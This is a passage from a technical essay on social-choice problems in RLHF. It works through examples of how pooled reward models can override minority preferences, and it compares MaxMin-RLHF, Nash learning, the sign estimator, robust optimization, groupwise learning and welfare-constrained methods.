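| Difference in utility | β = 1 | β = 4.6 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 56% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 76% | 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 99% | almost 100% |

With β = 1, the chance that a rater picks the option they prefer rises almost in a straight line with the strength of the preference, so a preference of 1 moves it about 18 times as far from 50% as a preference of 0.05 does. With β = 20, it moves only about twice as far, because the chance can't go above 100%. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that it is impossible to tell from perfectly consistent choices how strongly a person feels. A developer who finds more consistent raters may therefore learn less about how much is at stake for them.

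### Ninety mild preferences against ten strong ones

Suppose 90 users in 100 prefer answer A by 0.05 units each, and the other ten prefer B by 1 unit each. The utilitarian sum favours B, because choosing B gives the ten a total of 10 units more than A would, while choosing A gives the 90 4.5 units more than B would.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a pooled reward model learns an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data:

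p = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

Here pᵢ is the chance that a member of group i picks A, and ηᵢ is the share of comparisons that group i supplies. With β = 1, the 90 pick A 51.2% of the time and the ten pick it 26.9% of the time, so

p = 0.9 × 0.512 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.49

B wins 51% of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores it higher. With β = 20, the 90 pick A 73.1% of the time and the ten almost never do, so

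p = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.66

Now A wins, although nobody's utilities have changed. The ten were already choosing B every time, so the data would look the same if they cared ten times as much. The winner switches from B to A at a β of about 4.35.

All three welfare rules can rank this result below the alternative. Suppose A gives the 90 a utility of 0.55 and the ten a utility of 0, while B gives them 0.5 and 1. Average utility is 0.495 with A and 0.55 with B. The prioritarian sum of square roots is also higher with B. Maximin ranks B higher too, because the lowest utility is 0 with A and 0.5 with B.

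Pooling can also choose the option that is better by a utilitarian standard but worse by a prioritarian one. If B were worth only 0.4 to each of the ten, A would have the higher sum, 4.5 units to 4, and pooling would choose A at every value of β. B would still rank higher on the sum of square roots and on maximin.

Training can turn a modest lead in reward into near-total dominance. Developers usually limit how far RLHF may move a language model from its original behaviour, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that small errors in the reward can still have large effects. If A wins 66% of comparisons against B, its reward is 0.65 higher. If the original model writes A and B equally often and the training settings multiply that lead by 5, the odds of A become e^(5 × 0.65), or about 26 to 1, so the trained model writes A 96% of the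 time.

The ten would fare better under a model that only reproduced the raters' choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a model when choices are perfectly consistent and each group makes up the same share of the raters for every question. On average, the model has the same effect as a random dictatorship, in which one person chosen at random decides, so the ten in the example would get their answer a tenth of the time.

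Some developers discard even more information before they fit a model. According to Halpern and colleagues, they often ask several raters to compare the same pair of answers, keep the majority's choice and treat the other choices as noise. With a large enough panel and β = 20, the data would show that people prefer A and would contain nothing about the ten.

### When there are more than two answers

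With only two answers, pooling favours the one that wins more than half the comparisons, but with three or more, a pooled reward model can override a majority. Under idealized conditions, it ranks answers by how often each one beats an alternative drawn at random from the data. Halpern and colleagues identify this with a voting rule called the Borda count, which tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

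Suppose 60 users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses consistently. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first. Without C, A would come first, winning 60% of its comparisons with B.

C might be a clumsier version of B, so whether the 40 get their way can depend on how many versions of their preferred answer the language model happened to write. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction, by Procaccia and others, that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. The correction requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

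### How badly a pooled model must fit a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues derive a minimum for the mismatch between a pooled reward model and a particular group. Let φ* stand for the settings of the pooled reward model and φᵤ* for those of a model fitted to group u alone. Then

‖φ* − φᵤ*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D)

The left side is the distance between the two models' settings. D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe each answer, η(u) is the group's share of the data, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. ε is the distance between group u's choice probabilities and those of some other group j, minus the largest distance between j and any group except u. The bound is useful only if ε is positive, so with several groups it may give no information about a minority that is unusual but not the most unusual. A second theorem extends the result to the finished language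 model, where the group's loss also has a lower bound that rises with ε and falls with η(u).

In the example at β = 20, the 90 pick A 73% of the time and the ten almost never do, so the pooled figure is 66%. That is about 7 percentage points from the majority's rate and 66 from the minority's. The second gap is nine times the first because the majority supplies nine times as much data.

Once a group is small, shrinking it further makes little difference to the bound. The factor 1 − η(u) rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the group's share falls from a half to a tenth, but only to 0.99 as the share falls to a hundredth. For small groups, the bound depends mostly on how distinctive their preferences are.

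The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result compares the pooled model with one built for the group alone. When people disagree, any single model will fall short of that standard for somebody, so the theorem doesn't show that pooling makes the wrong compromise. In the example, choosing B would leave the 90 slightly short of their ideal, even though B is the better choice under all three welfare rules. Distances between choice probabilities can also be the same for a group that A would ruin and a group that consistently dislikes A a little.

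### Testing the reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how well a pooled reward model predicts each group's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with conflicting preferences, and varied the ratio of the groups in the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
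| 2:1 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 6:1 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 10:1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most of the damage to the minority occurs by the time the majority is twice as large. At that ratio, the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would, presumably because it predicts the majority's choice where the groups disagree. The majority gains much less than the minority loses.

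The last column gives both groups equal weight, and it falls from 0.69 to 0.57. A developer could easily miss this decline if the test data had the same 10:1 mix as the training data, because overall accuracy would then be (10 × 0.716 + 0.42)/11, or 0.69, the same as for equal groups.

The raters in this test were simulated, and the test data included only ten from each group. The minority's accuracy fell at every step, as the theory predicts, but the exact figures may not hold for real people.

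In a smaller experiment, the minority lost out even though the two groups' preferences were compatible. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. The majority, who made up 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length. The minority wanted short reviews and didn't care whether they were positive. Short, positive reviews would have suited everyone, but ordinary RLHF produced very positive, long ones. The alternative method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose did produce short, positive reviews.

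### The worst case for average utility

These tests don't measure how much well-being society as a whole loses through pooling. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss by a training method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average. In the 90/10 example, choosing A instead of B gives a ratio of 0.55 to 0.495, or 1.11, but other cases are much worse.

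Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 32% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The remaining 68% get 0 from the special answer and 0.05 from each of the others. With β = 20, every pair of answers splits the users almost exactly in half, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.32, compared with 0.034 for each of the others. If there are many answers, any method will probably miss the special one and get about a ninth of the achievable average utility.

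By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The formula is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1, so it measures how much more each unit of a weak preference shows up in the data than each unit of a strong one. It is close to 1 when β is small and close to β/2 when β is large.

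Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Without a reward model, it finds a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in people's comparisons. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no single answer beats both others. Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time.

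For RLHF without any limit on how far the model may move, the upper bound is the square of the formula.

| β | Chance of picking a worthless answer over a perfect one | Nash learning | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 10 | 100 |

Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion is at least roughly β when β is large, about twice that of Nash learning. They consider β = 4.6 a reasonable illustration, since people would then make the wrong choice 1% of the time even when the stakes are as high as possible. At that value, Nash learning's guarantee of about 2.3 still allows a loss of more than half the achievable average utility.

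Nash learning doesn't help in the 90/10 example. At β = 20, A beats B in 66% of comparisons, so it would always choose A, as RLHF would without the limit. Its advantage is in the worst case, and it can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain.

RLHF does far worse in some cases when it must keep the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose β is 10 and there are three possible answers, with these utilities:

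| Answer | 9,998 users in 10,000 | The other two users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

C is clearly best. Suppose it also appears in the comparison data tens of thousands of times as often as A or B, so the reward model's scores for A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because the two unusual users always choose it over C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. If the original language model almost never writes C, and training has to preserve that, RLHF can only select between A and B, and it selects B even though B's average utility is one five-hundredth of A's.

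Pooling has favored a minority of two at the expense of nearly everyone else. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with β, and can be unlimited if the developer doesn't choose the two answers in each pair independently of each other.

### A defence of RLHF

That example depends on comparison data that are very different from the language model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLHF then has a distortion of order β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

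Oko and colleagues study a version of RLHF with clipping, which caps extreme rewards. They find that when the data and the original model differ, the distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to β × B. B is a limit on the logarithm of how often an answer appears in the comparison data divided by how often the original model writes it. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold mismatch gives a B of 2.3 and a thousandfold mismatch gives only 6.9. In the example with three answers, the ratio for C can be as large as we like.

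The two papers therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about which case deserves attention. When a developer asks raters to compare answers written by the original model, the data and the model should match fairly well, which favours the reply. The match is worse if the developer reuses comparisons of another model's answers, or adds answers that the model rarely writes, as Zhang and colleagues did to include more traditional and religious ones. Adding such answers helps a minority whose preferred answer would otherwise be missing, and if the mismatch is modest, the worst-case loss should be modest too.

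*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree. This seems fair as a claim about average utility, but a distortion of order β can still be a large loss when people choose consistently, and a small average loss may fall entirely on a few people. In the 90/10 example, choosing A lowers the average by only 10%, but the ten get a worthless answer instead of a perfect one. The loss is 18% when measured by the equally distributed equivalent for the square root, and 100% under maximin. Gölz and colleagues accept that a high average is necessary for good alignment but not sufficient.

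Both papers also assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Aouad and colleagues drop that assumption in an example where 70% of users prefer one answer by 1 and the other 30% prefer an alternative by some larger amount. With β = 1, the first answer wins at least 51% of comparisons however large that amount is, so the harm from choosing it has no limit.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues trace part of the problem to how pooling weights people. When the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the pooled model learns a weighted average of everyone's preferences, with more weight on people whose choices are less predictable. The people who care most therefore get the least weight. For a single comparison, unpredictability is p(1 − p), where p is a person's chance of picking the first answer. It is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and about 0.01 for someone who picks the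 same answer 99% of the time.

One remedy, the sign estimator, changes how training penalizes mistakes. Ordinary training penalizes a reward model according to how confident it was in the wrong answer, and also rewards it for becoming more confident in the right one. The sign estimator counts only how many comparisons the model gets wrong, so it follows the majority's choice on each pair wherever a single set of scores can do so.

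Following the majority maximizes average utility only if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Choices then split evenly between two answers with the same average utility, and if one has a higher average, it wins more than half the time. Ordinary pooling can still go wrong under this assumption, because it has to fit one set of scores to many pairs at once and gives people with strong preferences too little weight.

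Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins", AI imitations of real people based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The sign estimator reduced the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the twins' average utility from 12% to 8%. The angle between the learned preferences and the true average fell from 63° to 41°, where 0° is a perfect match. The twins' preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry.

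The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each, even though the estimator didn't need data on who made each comparison. One drawback is that, in theory, halving its error takes about eight times as much data.

In the 90/10 example, preferences are far from symmetric. The average user prefers B by 0.055. The 90 differ from that average by about 0.1 in favour of A, and the ten differ from it by about 0.95 in favour of B. The sign estimator follows the majority, so at β = 20 it chooses A, as ordinary pooling does. Symmetry may be a reasonable assumption for tastes such as answer length, but it is least plausible when an answer is slightly convenient for most people and disastrous for a few.

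### Asking each person more than once

Different societies can produce identical data. At β = 20, A would also win 66% of comparisons if all 100 users preferred it by 0.033, and in that case choosing A would be right. Halpern and colleagues show that this ambiguity arises even with two answers, unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its utility.

Asking each person a second question can help distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a split between groups. Suppose everyone compares the same pair twice and answers independently each time. If all 100 people mildly prefer A, about 45% of them will contradict themselves. In the 90/10 example, only about 35% will, because the ten choose B both times. Real people may remember their first answer, so a developer would need to ask about different pairs. According to Halpern and colleagues, under fairly mild conditions,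 two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole range of preferences in a population. The time people take to choose can also show how strongly they feel.

If two answers each win half the comparisons, everyone may be indifferent between them, or half the population may find one answer unbearable while the other half needs it. Prioritarians and defenders of maximin have particular reason to want to know which is the case. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, and two can only if the developer records which comparisons came from the same person.

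## Training objectives that protect the worst-off group

A developer that records who made each comparison can train a model for the people it serves worst rather than for the average rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several alternatives to pooling that make the rule for combining preferences explicit, though some are not yet settled practice. One of these alternatives, MaxMin-RLHF by Chakraborty and colleagues, applies maximin to groups of raters.

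### Training for whichever group is served worst

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts the raters into groups. The developer picks the number of groups, say two, and starts with one reward model for each. Each rater joins the group whose reward model best predicts her choices overall. The developer then refits each reward model to its group's choices, sorts the raters again, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Raters who like short answers end up together even though nobody asked them about length.

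The second stage trains the language model. Let rᵤ be the average score that group u's reward model gives to the language model's answers. Training maximizes

the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model

At each step, the training program scores the current answers with every reward model, finds the group with the lowest score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score. Once that group catches up, another may become the worst served.

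To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues again had GPT-4 simulate the raters, 30 from each of two opposed groups. After four rounds of sorting, every rater was in the right group. GPT-4 then judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's on 50 prompts.

| Training | Majority's win rate | Minority's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
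| One reward model, 1:1 mix | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 mix | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 mix | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 mix | 55.1% | 45.1% |

A win rate below 50% means the group would have been better off with the original model, so ordinary RLHF on the 10:1 mix was worse for the minority than no further training. The majority did slightly better with MaxMin-RLHF than with ordinary RLHF on that mix. Two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern, with the minority's win rate rising from 46% to 56% in one and from 45% to 56% in the other.

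The comparison with the 10:1 mix overstates the method's benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF had equal numbers of raters from both groups. Compared with a single reward model trained on an equal mix, the minority gained 8 points in the first pair of groups and only 2 or 3 in the other two. Balancing the raters would therefore have produced about half of the improvement in the first pair and most of it in the others. With only fifty prompts, a win rate also has a standard error of about 7 points if each prompt gives one independent comparison.

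### Between the sum and the minimum

The majority can escape without a loss only if some answers suit both groups. Suppose instead that 90 users want answer A and ten want answer B, and that everyone gets a utility of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other. If the model writes A with probability q, the 90 get q each on average and the ten get 1 − q. For a prioritarian sum with priority parameter γ, the best q satisfies

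q / (1 − q) = 9^(1/γ)

| γ | How often the model writes A | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.89 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 90% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.70 |
| Infinity (maximin) | 50% | 0.50 |

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so Nash welfare ranks outcomes exactly as the prioritarian sum with γ = 1 does. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both answers give the same total utility, but with two people the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare favours the first answer.

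In the table, Nash welfare gives each group its preferred answer in proportion to the group's size. Under maximin, the majority loses half its utility, and it would lose just as much if only one user in a million wanted B.

Nash welfare comes from bargaining theory. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) summarizes the original version, in which each party has a disagreement point, the utility it gets without an agreement. The solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains over those points. Suppose two people can share 10 units, and without a deal the first would have nothing and the second would have 4. The solution splits the remaining 6 equally, so they end up with 3 and 7. Measured this way, Nash welfare preserves any advantage people would have without a deal.

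A product objective also protects only the parties included in it. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to maximize √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. They define L as a mixture of answer quality, a penalty for long answers, and a reward for following a set reasoning format. The objective falls to zero if either U or L does, so training can't ignore either party. The method raised this measure by 7.2% over other training methods on four sets of tasks. But when a landlord asks such a model for a letter to his tenant, the product includes the landlord's welfare and the model's but not the tenant's.

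### Protecting groups without labels

MaxMin-RLHF needs enough choices from each rater to sort her into a group. Distributionally robust optimization can do without any record of who chose what. As *DARC* (2026) describes it, training minimizes the loss in the worst case over a set U of possible datasets near the real one:

minimize the largest value of E_Q[loss] for any Q in U

The choice of U determines which groups are protected. One simple choice lets Q weight any comparison up to 1/α times as heavily as the real data do. The worst-case Q then puts all its weight on the share α of comparisons that the model predicts worst. No group that supplies at least that share of the data can have a higher average loss than these comparisons, since they are the worst ones. With α = 0.1, the guarantee covers every group that supplies at least a tenth of the data, including groups nobody has thought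 of. A group half that size could have an average loss twice as high as the guaranteed limit.

However, the comparisons a model predicts badly may just be users' mistakes. In the earlier example, 90 users slightly prefer A and ten strongly prefer B. If choices are fairly consistent (β = 20), about 34 comparisons in 100 favour B, and 24 of those come from majority users who picked the answer they like less. With α = 0.1, the robust objective scores A and B equally. That tie is better for the ten than ordinary pooling, but the objective would also produce it if all 100 users slightly preferred A, since the data would be the same.

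Researchers have applied the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) differ mainly in how they measure the distance between datasets. Both belong to a tradition that guards against differences between the training data and later use, whether or not those differences involve a minority.

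If the developer has group labels, it can minimize the highest loss of any group, as Ramesh and colleagues do in Group Robust Preference Optimization. *TPO* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its worst case covers errors in the preference labels, changes in the mix of prompts, and changes in the weight of each group.

Brodkey and colleagues object that controlling the highest loss doesn't bring each group close to its own best result. For example, if one group chooses at random, no model can get that group's average log loss below about 0.69. Another group's loss could then rise from 0.1 to 0.69 without changing the maximum.

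### A different answer for each group

Brodkey and colleagues propose groupwise learning, which compares each group's outcome with the best it could have had. The aim of Nash learning is to find a mix of answers that no other mix beats. Groupwise learning pursues this aim within each of several groups at once, and a user may belong to more than one group.

The developer lists the groups before training. The method keeps a mix of answers and a weight for each group. A user who belongs to two groups, such as parents and home workers, gets a blend of their mixes. She compares two answers, usually one drawn from her current blend and one chosen at random from the rest. The method then shifts both groups' mixes towards the answer she prefers, and it increases a group's weight if that group's mix did better than the blend. The final policy is the average of all the versions from training.

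In the main test, the researchers used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person in the training data. The six groups were everyone together and five others based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

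| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Equal mix, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Same method with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group gets about 78% of what the best single mix would give it, and 1.08 means about 93%. For coffee, serving all four equally often did almost as well as groupwise learning. Nash learning gave higher average utility than the equal mix but lower utility for several groups. The equal mix did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

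Groupwise learning had the lowest distortion in every group and overall, so the majority was again no worse off. This was possible because parents and non-parents could get different coffees.

### Maximizing the sum with limits on harm

When one model has to make the same decision for everybody, helping one group can mean harming another. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize the sum of people's welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. They assume that options have measurable features, such as how long a patient has waited for a kidney, and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Let θₙ be the list of person n's weights. Let ψ, the model's impact, be how much of each feature its choices deliver compared with choosing at random. Person n's welfare is then θₙ·ψ, and the problem is to

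maximize Σ wₙ(θₙ·ψ), subject to θₙ·ψ ≥ bₙ for every n

where wₙ is the weight on person n's welfare and bₙ is her guaranteed minimum. Everything here is linear in ψ, so standard software can solve it exactly. If every bₙ is zero, nobody does worse than under random choice. Another option is to let each person lose no more than, say, 5% of the most she could have gained. If everyone's guarantee is the highest minimum that the model can achieve for all of them, the method follows maximin and uses the sum to break ties. To protect a group, the designer replaces θₙ with the group's average weights.

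Maximizing the total subject to these guarantees gives the same solution as maximizing a weighted sum with extra weight on the people whose guarantees are binding. As the guarantees tighten, the total falls slowly at first and then faster.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on real people's choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, answering chatbot users and resolving trolley problems, where respondents choose who dies. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Ordinary RLHF, a random dictatorship and even maximizing total welfare each left some of them worse off than random choice would have. The guarantees eliminated these cases, but stricter guarantees reduced average welfare more. Nearly all of that loss came from accommodating a small number of people. For comparison, total welfare under a random dictatorship was 16% below the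 best achievable sum in the kidney data, 26% below it in the chatbot data and 42% below it in the trolley problems.

Guaranteeing every individual a minimum outcome can give one person a lot of power. If her weights are the exact opposite of everyone else's and all the guarantees are zero, nobody can do better than under random choice, because anything the others like would hurt her. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a softer version in which people must accept a personal loss if society's gain is large enough relative to it. They also describe a limit on how much the others may lose by accommodating any one person.

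### Choosing whose feedback to buy

A developer can also protect badly served people when it collects the data. Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use an AI model to predict what people would choose, and the predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat whose comparison to buy next as a question of social welfare.

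They measure how well the training data represent person i by Uᵢ, which is 1 minus the average squared error of her labels. A label bought from her has no error. The method maximizes

Σ wᵢ g(Uᵢ + 0.5)

where g is an Atkinson function and wᵢ lets the developer favour a chosen target group. It uses three other AI models to estimate which predicted labels are wrong, then repeatedly buys the comparison with the largest estimated gain. "Welfare" here means only that the labels are accurate, so someone could score highly and still be harmed by the finished model.

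The main tests used synthetic people from four regions and simulated the purchase of labels. For the African personas, buying a fifth of the labels raised the average of Uᵢ from 0.82 to 0.90, and the average for the worst-represented tenth from 0.77 to 0.88. Buying the same number at random raised these averages to only 0.86 and 0.82.

With a plain sum, doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the personas raised that group's average by 9 to 10 percentage points and directed more than a third of the purchases to it, but the overall average fell and the worst-represented tenth did worse. Adding a strong priority for the badly represented (γ = 6) recovered part of their loss. Together, the doubled weight and the priority raised the target group's average by about 4 points and lowered the overall average by 0.1 to 0.2 points, compared with a plain sum and equal weights.

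Without a target group, raising γ from 0 to 6 helped the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points. The 0.5 inside the function is probably one reason, because it shrinks the relative differences between people. A gain for someone at 0.77 therefore counts only about 1.26 times as much as the same gain for someone at 0.82.

Language models trained on the data, with γ = 6 and extra weight on the target group, achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought. Changing the priorities mattered even less after training. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues varied them, no measure moved by more than 0.13 points for people in the training data. The advantage over random buying was at least 0.37 points, so finding the wrong labels helped more than deciding whom to favour.

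### Who defines the groups

In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer chooses the number of groups. If two reward models have to cover three kinds of rater, the smallest kind joins whichever group fits it less badly, and that group's average hides its preferences. The method also groups raters by their choices, so people who choose alike end up together even if they have very different amounts at stake.

Groupwise learning requires the developer to name the groups and know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and in use. People may not want to tell a chatbot their religion or whether they have children. Halpern and colleagues describe an approach that doesn't use groups. It fits a collection of reward models so that, for any two answers, the share of reward models that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it.

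An objective that takes the minimum over groups ignores their size, so even a small group can gain a lot of influence by being recognized as separate. A few dozen coordinated accounts with extreme tastes could form their own group and, as the worst served, steer the training. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees concentrate power in whoever sets those guarantees, but add that ordinary RLHF already gives such power to whoever chooses the raters.

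### Whether the groups' scores are comparable

To train for the worst-served group, a developer has to know which group that is, and preference comparisons alone can't identify it. A reward model's predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score from the minority's reward model would change none of its predictions, but the minority would then appear the best served, and MaxMin-RLHF would train for the majority alone. Chakraborty and colleagues describe no step that puts the groups' scores on a common scale.

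The size of a unit is also uncertain, because a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger score differences, whether they care more or just read more carefully.

The other methods avoid some of this. Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's zero at the result of random choice, and a limit of 5% of each person's best result makes the choice of unit irrelevant too. Nash welfare ranks options the same way whatever unit is used, since doubling one group's utilities doubles every product, but its ranking depends on the zero. Groupwise learning compares each group with its own best result, so it doesn't require judging which of two groups is worse off.

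These solutions discard information about how much each person has at stake. If each person can lose at most 5% of her own best result, someone who cares about the font gets the same protection as someone who could lose her home. To treat them differently, a developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as people's health, income or housing.

### People who supply no comparisons

All these methods consider only people in the data when identifying the worst-off. If a tenant has supplied no comparisons, the sorting can't put her in a group and no guarantee covers her. Giving the landlord's choices more weight doesn't reveal hers. Ding and colleagues' method can collect feedback only from people already on its list. If a badly served group stops using the product, the minimum over the remaining groups may rise.

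Brodkey and colleagues' error bound shows how protection weakens as a group shrinks. For a group that makes up a share p of users, with T comparisons in total, some other mix of answers might beat the learned policy within the group by a margin of up to

ε = 8√(RH/(Tp)) + 8RH/(Tp)

R and H depend on things like the number of answers, the number of groups and the required confidence. Tp is the number of comparisons the developer can expect from the group. As p approaches zero, ε grows without limit. The margin cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once ε passes 1.

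Reducing ε to 0.1 takes about 200,000 comparisons from the group, assuming four answers, six groups, 95% confidence and the same limit on how far the model may move as in the coffee study. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 users, the full dataset would need about 200 million comparisons. The bound is very cautious, and groupwise learning did well in the coffee study with only about 3,000 people. But at p = 0 there is no bound, because the developer has learned nothing about what the group wants.

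### Private answers and shared decisions

Personalization takes the idea of separate answers furthest by giving each user her own reward function. Few people make enough comparisons to train a model from scratch. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers therefore describe each user by a few numbers within a shared model and estimate those numbers from a handful of choices.

If the answers are private, personalization can remove the conflict. Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which half the users want one answer and half want another. Any single mix of the two answers gives an average utility of 0.5, but a model that knows who wants what gives everyone a utility of 1. Halpern and colleagues mention that personalization may also narrow the range of information users see and reinforce their existing views. Some researchers therefore want to limit it.

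Personalization can't settle a decision that binds everyone. A kidney goes to one patient, and a street in Leonia can't be closed for the residents' benefit and open to drivers at the same time. Someone still has to choose whether the objective is a sum, a minimum or a set of guarantees.

The guarantees also don't cover everyone a decision affects. In the kidney data, respondents chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on features such as years on the waiting list. The guarantee protects respondents from a model that too often decides against their views. The patient who doesn't get the kidney has no such protection, and his welfare counts only as far as respondents care about it.

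Many chatbot answers that seem to affect only the user also affect other people. A personalized chatbot might learn that a landlord likes firm letters and write him firmer ones. Personalization would serve him better, along with every other user who got the answers they wanted. But his tenant could end up worse off than under a model that ignored the landlord's preferences.
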